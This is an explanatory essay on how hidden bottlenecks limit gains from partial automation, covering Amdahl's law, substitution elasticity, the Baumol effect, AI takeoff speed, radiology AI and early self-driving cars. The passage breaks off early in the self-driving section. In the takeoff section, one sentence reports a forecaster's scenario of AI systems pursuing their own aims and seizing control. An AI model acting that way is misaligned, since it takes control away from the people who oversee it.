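# Hidden bottlenecks after partial automation, and what they mean for the speed of AI takeoff

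## What is a hidden bottleneck, and what is takeoff speed?

When a machine takes over the best-known task in a job, the output of the whole job often rises much less than people expected, because another step starts to limit it. That step is a hidden bottleneck, which nobody worried about while the best-known task was slow. Hospitals, robotaxi companies and software firms have all run into them. Economists and AI researchers now argue over whether the same thing will happen on a larger scale, where steps that machines cannot yet do would slow AI systems that carry out AI research, and the economy with them.

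Computer security offers a small, recent example. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave about fifty organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit. The company also used its models to scan open-source software, code that anyone may read and that volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) shows that the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent as real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, some of them unreviewed, and had patched 629 flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, had already said that the speed of finding flaws used to limit progress in software security, but that the limit was now the speed of verifying, disclosing and patching them.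 A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

Overworked maintainers explain only part of the backlog, because some of the findings never needed a fix. VulnCheck, a security firm that has tracked the Glasswing project from the start, reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic's public ledger marks only 217 findings as "fixed". Just 15 of those fixes arrived in the two months when the total number of findings grew by nearly 12,000. But VulnCheck also counted more than 1,600 duplicates, and the maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

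Large firms using the same model for the same task had hardly any bottleneck. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the big US technology firms that had early access to the model with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. This is probably because a company fixes its own code, while a flaw in open-source code usually has to wait for a volunteer. Anthropic gives the same reason for why its business customers patch quickly.

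A job's headline task is the one outsiders define the job by and test machines on. Here it is finding flaws. For a radiologist it is reading scans, for a driver steering, and for a programmer writing code. Under partial automation, machines do some of the tasks an output needs and people still do the rest. A bottleneck is the step whose limited capacity sets the pace of the whole process. It is hidden if it limits output after automation and either did not limit output before or was not counted. Patching is an example, because people had always patched software but had seldom had so many patches to write. Pass-through is the part of a productivity gain at one step that reaches the final output, and it was small in the open-source half of this case.

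Pass-through can stay small for decades. Scannell recounts in an essay for the OECD that drug research tools such as DNA sequencing gained efficiency even faster than computer chips, while the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending fell roughly a hundredfold in the decades to 2010. That fall has several causes, and bottlenecks may not be the largest. Still, a forecast of drug output based on the price of sequencing would have been wrong even about the direction of change.

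### Amdahl's law

How much one faster step speeds up a whole job is a matter of arithmetic. Take a job that needs one unit of time, and let p be the share of that time that goes on the headline task. A machine now does that task s times as fast. The headline task takes p/s, everything else still takes 1 − p, and dividing the old time by the new gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. In a ten-hour job with eight hours of headline work, p is 0.8. A machine that works ten times as fast cuts the eight hours to 48 minutes, so the job takes 2.8 hours and the speed-up is about 3.6. Even an infinitely fast machine would leave the other two hours of work, so the speed-up cannot exceed 5.

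Making the machine faster soon adds little. Increasing its speed from ten times human speed to a hundred times raises the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8. Halving the two hours of other work, while the machine stays at ten times human speed, would raise it to 5.6. Even an infinitely fast machine could not achieve that if the other work still took two hours.

Now suppose somebody has to spend an hour checking the machine's output. The speedup in the tenfold case falls to 10/3.8, or about 2.6, and the ceiling falls from 5 to 3.3. That hour would not appear on any time sheet from the old job, because nobody had to spend it then. A forecaster who measured p exactly could still have overestimated the speedup in the tenfold case by about a third.

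Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, made the original argument without equations, in reply to engineers who wanted to build faster computers by linking many processors. He observed that about 40 per cent of the instructions computers executed went on data-management "housekeeping", and that this share had hardly changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed to run only in sequence, so extra processors would not speed it up. A special-purpose machine might halve the share but was unlikely to cut it to a third, so housekeeping alone would limit throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate. He concluded that effort put into parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much. He added that engineers had so far overcome every such obstacle, and that it was always hard to foresee how they would overcome the next.

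The formula assumes that the size of the job is fixed, which is its weakest point as a forecast. When a task becomes easier, people often do more of it. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, notes that computer scientists have made a similar point since 1988 with Gustafson's law, which says that people use extra capacity to solve larger problems in the same amount of time. The formula also treats p as fixed, although machines may learn to do some of the remaining work, which would raise p. With an infinitely fast machine, the ceiling on the speedup is 1/(1 − p), which is 5 when p is 0.8, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99, and there is no ceiling when p is 1.

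Liang applies the argument to people who work with AI agents, programs that complete multi-step tasks on their own. The human still has to say what is wanted, check the result, correct errors and divide the task into pieces an agent can handle. If each of these kinds of work grows in proportion to the task, so does the total, however good the agent is. In Liang's simulations, a more capable agent that caught many of its own mistakes cut human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, but a task twice as long still took twice the effort. Human effort stops growing with the task only when all four kinds of work fall to zero, and the change is then abrupt. Liang acknowledges that the model assumes this proportionality, and that an agent that learned during the task could break it. Checking is hard to drop because small error rates compound. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of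 the time completes a hundred steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time.

### Elasticity of substitution

Amdahl's formula concerns the time that one job takes. For a firm or a whole economy, economists also ask how easily buyers and producers can replace a scarce input with a plentiful one. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures this. If one input becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to another, σ is the percentage by which producers increase their use of the first relative to the second. Two inputs are complements if σ is below 1, as with a kitchen and a cook, and the scarce one then limits output. They are substitutes if σ is above 1.

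The usual way to build σ into a model is the CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. With two inputs X₁ and X₂ and a weight a between 0 and 1, output is

Y = [a·X₁^ρ + (1 − a)·X₂^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If the inputs have equal weights of one half and both start at 1, output is also 1. Suppose X₁ then grows without limit while X₂ stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, the term with X₁ shrinks toward zero, and output rises toward (½)^(−1), which is 2. If σ is 0.25, ρ is −3 and output rises toward the cube root of 2, a gain of about 26 per cent. If σ is 1, the function becomes √(X₁X₂) and output has no ceiling. Output also has no ceiling at any higher σ.

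| σ | Output when X₁ is 10 times larger | 100 times larger | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling |

Any value of σ below 1 implies a ceiling on output, and economists who warn about bottlenecks often rest their case on this. But the ceiling can be high. In the row for 0.8, it is sixteen times the starting output, which an economy growing at 3 per cent a year would need more than ninety years to reach. The height of the ceiling depends heavily on how far σ is below 1 and on the weight on the input that stays scarce.

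With equal weights and σ = 0.5, the CES function is the same formula as Amdahl's law with p = ½. An example from Coey (2025) helps show why. An economy makes only houses and code, people want them strictly in pairs, and half the workforce makes each. Coding then becomes infinitely productive. If the coders can retrain as builders, everyone ends up building houses and output doubles. If they can't, the number of houses stays the same and output doesn't rise. So how much a bottleneck limits output depends on whether the people freed by automation can work on it. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* has a similar pair of sectors, think-pieces and buildings, and suggests that writing a hundred times faster might only double the size of the economy, which matches the 0.5 row of the table.

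Economists call a task a weak link if output cannot do without it and an abundance of other inputs cannot replace it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) restates a similar, formal definition by the economist Pascual Restrepo. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task does too, or when one more unit of it becomes worth more than any fixed amount. This definition is broad enough to include the scarce input at σ = 1, where output has no ceiling, so a task can be a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense and still leave room for enormous growth.

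Together, the two formulas contain three quantities that a forecaster would want to know: the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Benjamin Jones (2025) bases his account of AI in science on the same three quantities in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. Published tests of AI systems mostly provide evidence about productivity.

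### The Baumol effect

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), the economist William Baumol worked out how bottlenecks affect a whole economy over time. He divided economic activities into two groups by the role labour plays in them. Manufacturing belongs to the first group. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how many hours of work went into it, so manufacturers can keep cutting those hours. In the second group, which includes teaching and live music, the labour is itself what people pay for. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour, and critics would object to an attempt to reduce that.

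His model has one sector in which output per worker never changes and one in which it grows at a steady rate r. Workers can move between the sectors, so wages in both rise at the same rate as productivity in the growing sector. Unit costs in that sector stay flat because each worker's output rises as fast as their wage. In the stagnant sector, wages rise but output per worker does not, so unit costs rise without limit.

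The outcome depends on how buyers respond. If they care about the price, they buy less and less from the stagnant sector, and it may vanish. Baumol mentions hand-made pottery and great houses that needed a large staff. If they keep buying both products in the same proportion as before, as they roughly do with education, more and more workers must move into the stagnant sector. The economy's growth rate is then r/(1 + K·e^(rt)), which falls towards zero, where t is time and K depends on how the workforce was divided at the start. With equal workforces at the start (K = 1) and r at 2 per cent, growth begins at 1 per cent a year and drops to about 0.7 per cent after 35 years and 0.24 per cent after a century, when 88 per cent of workers are in the stagnant sector.

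If r is raised to 20 per cent, growth still slows, from 10 per cent a year at the start to 2.4 per cent within a decade. Output approaches its limit sooner, but in both versions it can at most double, because it can never exceed what the whole workforce would produce in the stagnant sector.

The Baumol effect is the general tendency behind these results. Sectors or tasks whose productivity grows slowly take up a rising share of costs and come to determine overall growth. Statisticians calculate overall growth by weighting each sector's growth by its share of spending. If code becomes so cheap that people spend almost nothing on it, even a huge increase in code adds almost nothing to the total.

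Coey accepts this logic but thinks people draw the wrong lesson from it. Measured growth can fall to zero in a society that has become far richer, because the abundant goods become so cheap that they drop out of the statistics. If statisticians valued output at fixed prices, measured growth need not fall to zero. Coey also points out that σ can change. When one sector races ahead, inventors have a strong reason to look for ways to use its products in place of the scarce ones. Baumol acknowledged this about his own best example, live performance, writing that the mass media had created close substitutes for it. The 1967 model is also hard to apply to AI because it fixes each activity in one of two groups, and much of the present argument concerns tasks that may move from the slow group to the fast one.

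### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed means how quickly AI goes from helping with much of the work to far exceeding human ability, and how quickly the economy follows. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, proposes measuring it as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson gave even odds that this would take less than three years. He made that forecast when he estimated AI's economic impact at under $100 billion a year, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but the definition is still useful.

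The word "could" matters here because Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff, how fast AI systems improve, from impact takeoff, how fast they change a given field once people use them. He expected capabilities takeoff to last about three years. He expected actual deployment to take about ten years to spread from 20 per cent to over 95 per cent of economic tasks, because new technologies normally take decades to show up in growth figures, workers and firms would resist, and people would rightly hesitate to hand over important decisions. He made an exception for AI systems that pursued their own aims and seized control, whose impact could then grow faster than slow human decisions had allowed.

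He also expected AI research to be different, with less regulation and with laboratories eager to use their own systems. So it helps to distinguish two kinds of acceleration. A software intelligence explosion is a runaway acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI improving AI software while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Explosive growth is economic growth whose rate keeps rising, far above the few per cent a year of recent history.

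A software-driven intelligence explosion is harder to achieve with a fixed stock of chips. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), when AI systems learn to do more kinds of research task, the same computing power has to cover more tasks. Only gains in efficiency, which let the same chips run more AI labour, act like growth in the population of researchers. Growth slows if each round of progress adds less research capacity than the next round requires. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) disputes an older and broader claim that self-improving systems quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad argues that this claim rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not supported.

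A bottleneck can slow one of these accelerations without affecting the other. The Gradient describes a biologist whose AI system summarises papers instantly but who must still pipette fluids into test tubes before writing the next paper. Someone improving a language model doesn't need to do that lab work but may run short of chips for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, computing power and data as inputs that could each become the constraint, depending on how complementary they are. The need to divide research into separate, useful tasks can also be a bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that two copies of the same discovery are worth no more than one, so suddenly adding many automated researchers helps only to the extent that they can work on different things.

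Faster research does not guarantee faster economic growth either. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes about 10 per cent of productivity growth to private research and development and about half to investment in equipment and other capital. Working from theory, the economists Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically, whereas automating research would speed up that change but might not be enough to cause it. A laboratory could therefore go through a software intelligence explosion while construction and medicine changed little, at least for a time.

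### What the dispute is about

Hidden bottlenecks could affect takeoff in several ways, and people often conflate them. They could slow the whole transition from partial to full automation, as each newly automated step exposes another that machines can't yet do. They could only delay takeoff, so that acceleration starts some years later but then proceeds at the pace forecasters had expected. Or they could cause a slow phase followed by a sharper rise than there would otherwise have been.

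Amdahl's formula shows how the last of these could happen. Suppose machines do 80 per cent of a job at ten times human speed, for an overall speed-up of 3.6. If they took over the remaining fifth now, at the same speed, the overall speed-up would rise to 10. Suppose instead that the remaining fifth can't be automated for years, while machines reach a thousand times human speed at the part they already do. The overall speed-up rises only from 3.6 to 5, and an observer could reasonably conclude that the technology has stalled. If machines then take over the last tasks at a thousand times human speed too, it jumps from 5 to 1,000. A longer delay makes this jump larger because machines have more time to get faster at the other tasks.

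That is the extreme case, and it requires the last steps to be automated at the same time. If they are automated one at a time, the rise is more gradual, and if one of them is a clinical trial that takes years whoever designs it, there is no jump. Davidson's essay still gives a reason to expect some steps to be automated close together. Firms usually have to reorganise their work before they can automate part of a job, which typically takes decades. If AI went from partial to full ability within a few years, firms would have little time to reorganise, and partial automation might arrive only slightly before full automation.

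Economists' models differ on whether bottlenecks will limit growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes several in which tasks that are hard to improve hold growth back, and one in which runaway growth is still possible if automation advances fast enough. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) presents the view of Charles Jones, a leading growth economist, who expects AI abilities to keep growing very rapidly but to add only modestly to economic growth over the medium term. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, papers by economists project output only 4 per cent higher by 2040, while AI researchers and company heads expect large effects within decades or even years. Coey attributes most of that gap to weak links. The two camps could accept every formula above and still disagree about which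 tasks will stay with people, and for how long.

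## Why has software that reads scans not replaced radiologists?

Radiologists are doctors who read X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected computers to replace radiologists within five years, as Knowable Magazine recounts. The next year researchers at Stanford released CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. It detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists, took less than a second per scan and ran on a single consumer graphics card.

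US hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress, 2025) is the usual starting point for explaining why. Mousa reports that diagnostic radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training posts that year and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 per cent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the same decade, so real pay rose by about a tenth.

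The number of posts has kept growing, though slowly. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025) reports 1,451, including those in interventional radiology, in which doctors use images to guide procedures. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports 1,478, again a record. It calls this a 5 per cent rise, but the two totals differ by about 2 per cent. The number of applicants fell in both years. Doctors who take these posts will qualify in the early 2030s, so the hospitals offering them don't expect Hinton's forecast to come true soon.

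The supply of software has grown much faster than doctors' use of it. By the end of March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,164 AI devices for radiology, about three quarters of all its AI authorisations, according to RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors*. Mousa's figure of "over 700" was probably low even in 2025. Use of these products has barely changed. Mousa cites an estimate that 48 per cent of radiologists used AI at all in 2024, and Seth, a radiologist at the software company Rad AI, still puts the share at roughly half in a 2026 article, *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*. In a 2025 survey, only 19 per cent of respondents who had started to pilot or deploy AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

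Mousa gives several reasons for the gap. Better software would remove some of them, but others come from law and insurance. Another is growth in the number of scans, which would keep radiologists busy even if the software were excellent and every regulator had approved it.

### Accuracy and coverage

Mousa reports that a model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when researchers test it on scans from other hospitals. Hospitals use different scanners and record their data differently, and a model can come to depend on features specific to the hospital that supplied its training data. Developers often have little chance to notice this. Of the 2024 models whose makers disclosed the number of test sites, 38 per cent were tested on data from only one hospital. Training sets also tend to leave out dark, blurred or ambiguous images, so they favour the cases that doctors find easiest.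 One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright streaks on the image.

Twenty points is at the bad end of the range, and a hospital can retrain a model or at least test it on its own scans first. But software from experienced firms has this weakness too. In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from Harrison.ai to exempt several types of radiology software from review before sale. Carey reports one of the agency's reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. For one category of detection software, the FDA had put on hold every application that it eventually cleared over several years, each time partly because of faults in the performance tests or their results. Many of the applicants already had a similar product on the market.

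The software also covers only part of a radiologist's work. Most of the models in Mousa's article look for one finding in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest CT, so a radiologist who wanted help with a normal day's scans would have to switch between dozens of them. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 per cent of models but only a minority of US imaging, and few products exist for the spine, the thyroid or the blood vessels.

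This constraint has weakened since Mousa wrote. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a chest X-ray tool that marks suspected abnormalities across the chest, as Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports. The tool is built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Other systems draft the written report. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, describes two for chest X-rays that received the FDA's "breakthrough" status in June, and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the same status for another in November. The status speeds up review but does not let a company sell the product.

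There is also some evidence from real use. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* reports a trial in which radiologists read the X-rays of 296 patients with help from a small general-purpose model that the researchers had adapted to chest images. The reports were better and reading took 18.3 per cent less time. That is a useful saving, but chest X-rays are the simplest common type of scan. A CT scan of the abdomen requires judging many organs at once, and Seth, who expects such models to do much more of the reading, still sees large gaps there.

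### Reading with the software's help

Radiologists had a disappointing experience with an earlier generation of such tools. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms, X-rays of the breast, in 1998. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying extra for its use in 2001, and by 2010 it was used in about 74 per cent of US mammograms. The software had done well in trials, but researchers who analysed 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven that adopted it carried out 20 per cent more biopsies but did not find more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018.

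Part of the problem was how doctors used the software's advice. In a 2004 trial that Mousa describes, 20 breast-screening specialists read a set of films with computer prompts, and another group read the same films without them. The group with prompts caught about half of the cancers, while the group without caught 68 per cent. The gap was widest where the software had missed the cancer, apparently because many readers took the absence of a prompt as a sign that the film was clear. Nina Kottler, a radiologist who oversees AI at a clinical technology company, told Knowable Magazine that she would speak to a colleague who accepted 99 per cent of the answers from a tool that was right 95 per cent of the time. Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a good system after one silly error.

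Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to examine every mark the software makes and decide whether it is real.

The best evidence that newer software can do better comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the national screening programme. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored up to 9, and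 two read those that scored 10, roughly the riskiest tenth. The software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were told to look at the image first and turn on the marks at the end, which gave them some protection against the error in the 2004 trial, although they could see the risk score from the start.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared.

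| MASAI result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with no clear rise in false alarms. It is harder to tell whether the women were better off. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance, so most of the extra cancers would not have appeared within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment that some women never needed. Hernström and colleagues favour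 the first interpretation, because the extra cancers were mainly small invasive tumours and there was no increase in the least aggressive kind of early growth.

The 44 per cent reduction is limited evidence about radiologists' jobs. It measures readings rather than hours, and a mammogram that the software has scored as risky may take longer to read than an ordinary one. Most of the reduction came from dropping the second reader, and a radiologist still looked at every image. The result therefore depends on the European practice of reading everything twice, whereas US clinics generally have only one reader.

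### From fewer readings to less work

Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated what a saving of this size would mean for a whole department. They collected staffing figures from all 16 breast centres in Norway's screening programme, which together have about 71 full-time radiologist positions. Reading screening mammograms took up 6.5 of those positions, or 9 per cent. If software replaced one of the two readers for every woman, that would fall to 4.5 per cent. The rest of the radiologists' time went to other work, including examining women with symptoms, doing further tests on women called back after screening, and meeting to settle doubtful cases. Hovda and colleagues allowed one minute per reading, although the median in their data was 25 seconds, so they are unlikely to have underestimated the share.

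Those other steps can also take up more time. The Norwegian centres call back 3.2 per cent of women. If software raised that to 5.5 per cent, the extra examinations would take 4.6 full-time positions, more than the 3.3 it saved. In MASAI, the increase in recalls was only 8 per cent. The same increase in Norway would take about half a position, while software would save nearly three on reading, a net saving of about 3 per cent of all radiologist time.

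Results for consensus meetings were worse in other trials and simulations. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to fit AI into screening, lists many set-ups that halved the number of first readings. The number of cases that went on to a joint decision fell by 29 per cent in one set-up and rose by 305 per cent in another. The result depends heavily on the threshold for raising an alarm, and a stricter setting in the second study cut that rise to 113 per cent. The consensus meeting is a clear example of a hidden bottleneck, because it hardly mattered while two people who mostly agreed read the scans.

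Staff radiologists at three hospitals spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images, according to a study that followed them in 2012. By Amdahl's law, software that read every scan instantly would therefore let a department do at most 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.6, times as much work. An 18.3 per cent cut in reading time, as in the chest X-ray trial, would let it do about 7 per cent more if the cut held for every type of scan.

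The 36 per cent figure doesn't fit every radiologist. One reader of Mousa's article checked the study's breakdown and found that talking to colleagues took only 17.8 per cent of the time. Most of the rest was teaching and interventional procedures, which many radiologists don't do, and the total included meals. For a radiologist who only read images and talked to colleagues, in the study's proportions, reading would be 67 per cent of the job and the ceiling would be about 3. Another reader noted that many radiologists now work from home and see almost no patients. For someone who spends 90 per cent of the day reading, the ceiling is 10. The time study is also fourteen years old and covers three hospitals. So a ceiling of 1.6 is fair for a teaching hospital but much too low for a remote reading service.

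A low ceiling on output doesn't protect jobs by itself either. If the 36 per cent figure were right, software read every scan instantly, and the number of scans stayed the same, a department of 100 radiologists could manage with 64. Nothing like that loss of jobs has happened. The time radiologists spend away from images can explain why software would not replace all of them, but not why it has replaced almost none.

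### Rules on reading without a doctor

Nearly all of this software still works under a doctor who reads the scan and signs the report. For a tool that assists a doctor, the FDA requires the maker to show that it performs as well as one already on the market. If the tool will work without one, the maker must also show that it will reject scans it can't handle, because a hidden fault could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed.

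A few products have met such a standard. IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage from diabetes, won US authorisation in 2018. It may examine only adults not already diagnosed with the condition. It needs two clear enough photographs of each eye, and must otherwise refer the patient to a specialist. In Europe, Oxipit has approval for software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that the Berlin company Vara won similar approval for breast screening in September 2026. Its software may close the cases it classes as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist must read each of the others. Vara says that about 97 per cent of screening mammograms are normal, so the approval could matter a great deal if screening programmes adopt the software.

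The evidence behind that approval is weaker than its headline result suggests. In the main study that Vara cites, which covered 463,094 women in Germany, cancer detection was 17.6 per cent higher with AI. But radiologists chose when to use the software, and they read every case, so the study did not test what happens when no radiologist reads the scan.

Software that may report scans without a human in one country may not be allowed to in another. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) explains that British radiation rules require a human to sign each report, so the use for which Oxipit has European approval is illegal in Britain. European screening programmes follow national guidelines, some of which bar reading by software alone. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes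 a scheme at a clinic in Singapore where software sorts all chest X-rays. Family doctors can act on the normal ones at once, which helps patients, but a radiologist still writes a report on every X-ray.

Insurers add a second barrier in the United States. Mousa quotes standard contract language that limits cover to scans reviewed by a licensed physician, and one insurer sells policies with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers fear that a single broken algorithm could lead to many claims at once. A manufacturer can overcome this barrier by taking on the risk itself, as the company behind IDx-DR does when clinics follow the label. According to Seth, most vendors instead disclaim responsibility for the diagnosis.

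Legal limits are only part of the reason. Nash and colleagues cite studies of chest X-ray software that, when set to catch more than 99 per cent of abnormal images, correctly cleared only 28 to 67 per cent of normal ones. Even if the law let the software clear scans on its own, a doctor would still have to read between a third and nearly three quarters of the normal X-rays, as well as all the abnormal ones. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* found a similar spread for prostate scans. Letting software handle the clear cases without a doctor would have saved 20 per cent of the reading at one hospital, 10 per cent at another and none at a third.

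### More scans

When reading gets faster, doctors may order more scans. Mousa gives the example of the switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s. Within a year of the switch, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital were 27 per cent more productive on plain X-rays and 98 per cent more productive on CT. The typical wait for an X-ray report on patients discharged from emergency departments fell from 76 hours to 38. Hospitals did not lay off radiologists. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 per cent, without a matching rise in visits to doctors. Whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional accidents, became a common choice.

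The timing fits, but it doesn't show that faster reading caused the rise. Scanners improved in the same years, and doctors may order more scans because the scans are better. Demand also kept growing after the switch to digital had had most of its effect. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* cites a study of more than 35,000 academic radiologists whose workload rose by 60 per cent between 2008 and 2020, before AI could have had much effect. An ageing population accounts for some of that growth. The cause of the extra scans makes little difference to employment, because growth of 60 per cent in twelve years would offset the entire 1.6-fold gain from instant reading.

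Screening is partly an exception, because the number of mammograms depends on whom the programme invites rather than on how many doctors choose to order. Policy can still raise that number. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the German study that Vara relies on, notes that recent guidelines also recommend screening women in their forties and early seventies.

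Rising demand also makes employment a poor measure of whether AI works. According to Nash and colleagues, Britain has 30 per cent fewer radiologists than it needs. An estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. If software doubled the output of British radiologists, hospitals would probably clear the backlog before cutting any posts.

### Could hospitals replace radiologists now?

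Some of the people who pay radiologists think the remaining obstacle is regulation. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospital system, the largest in the United States, told a panel in March 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if the industry were ready to take on the regulators. He proposed that software do the first reading, for example of mammograms, and that radiologists check only the scans it flagged as abnormal, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*. David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center network, said on the same panel that his hospitals' tools miss very few breast cancers and are "actually better than human beings", according to Tech Newsday's *NYC hospital chief says AI could take over some radiology work*.

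In reply, Jack Brunner, the head of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology chief fires back over claim AI could replace radiologists*. Doctors Council (2026), a union with members at Katz's own hospitals, said that AI should strengthen doctors' judgement, not replace it. Seth argued that radiologists' salaries are less than 1 per cent of hospital operating costs, so the savings would be small, while patients would bear the risk of errors that nobody had clearly accepted responsibility for. All of them have something at stake. Katz has a budget to balance, the union has members to protect, and Seth's employer sells software to radiologists.

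Katz has the stronger argument about software's ability to read screening mammograms. The MASAI trial supports the view that one reader with software does at least as well as two without, and European regulators have now approved something close to his proposal. But his savings depend on going from one reader to none, and no trial of that size has tested this. Langlotz gives a reason for caution, which is that software and radiologists make different mistakes. If software catches 95 per cent of the nodules in a set of lung scans and radiologists catch 90 per cent, the radiologists will still find some of the 5 per cent that the software missed. A hospital that removes the human reader loses those finds even when the software is better on average.

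It is hard to argue that software could replace a large share of radiologists. In Norway's breast centres, software that did every screening reading alone would free 9 per cent of radiologists' time, even though these centres specialise in the task where AI is strongest. American departments divide their work differently, and one that did little except screening could free far more time. But for most other scans, nobody has yet shown that software can safely read alone, so changing the law to allow it would not be enough.

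## What did self-driving cars still need people for?

Radiologists still look at nearly every scan, but software does all the driving in the taxis that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs in more than a dozen American cities. The first driverless rides for the public came fifteen years after the first vehicles steered themselves across a desert. Waymo still pays people to do the less noticeable parts of a taxi driver's job.

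### From the desert race to paid rides

In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle finished a desert course fastest. No vehicle finished, and the best covered about seven of the roughly 140 miles. A year later five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Neither course had pedestrians, traffic lights or passengers, so the races tested little besides steering. Contrary Research traces Waymo, Cruise and several other companies to people inspired by these races.

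Google began its own project, later renamed Waymo, in 2009, and by 2010 its cars could drive demonstration routes without help. Infante explains in *When will AI transform the economy* why such a demonstration is fairly easy. Engineers can fit the software to a route they know, and a car that occasionally makes a mistake will still complete most trips.

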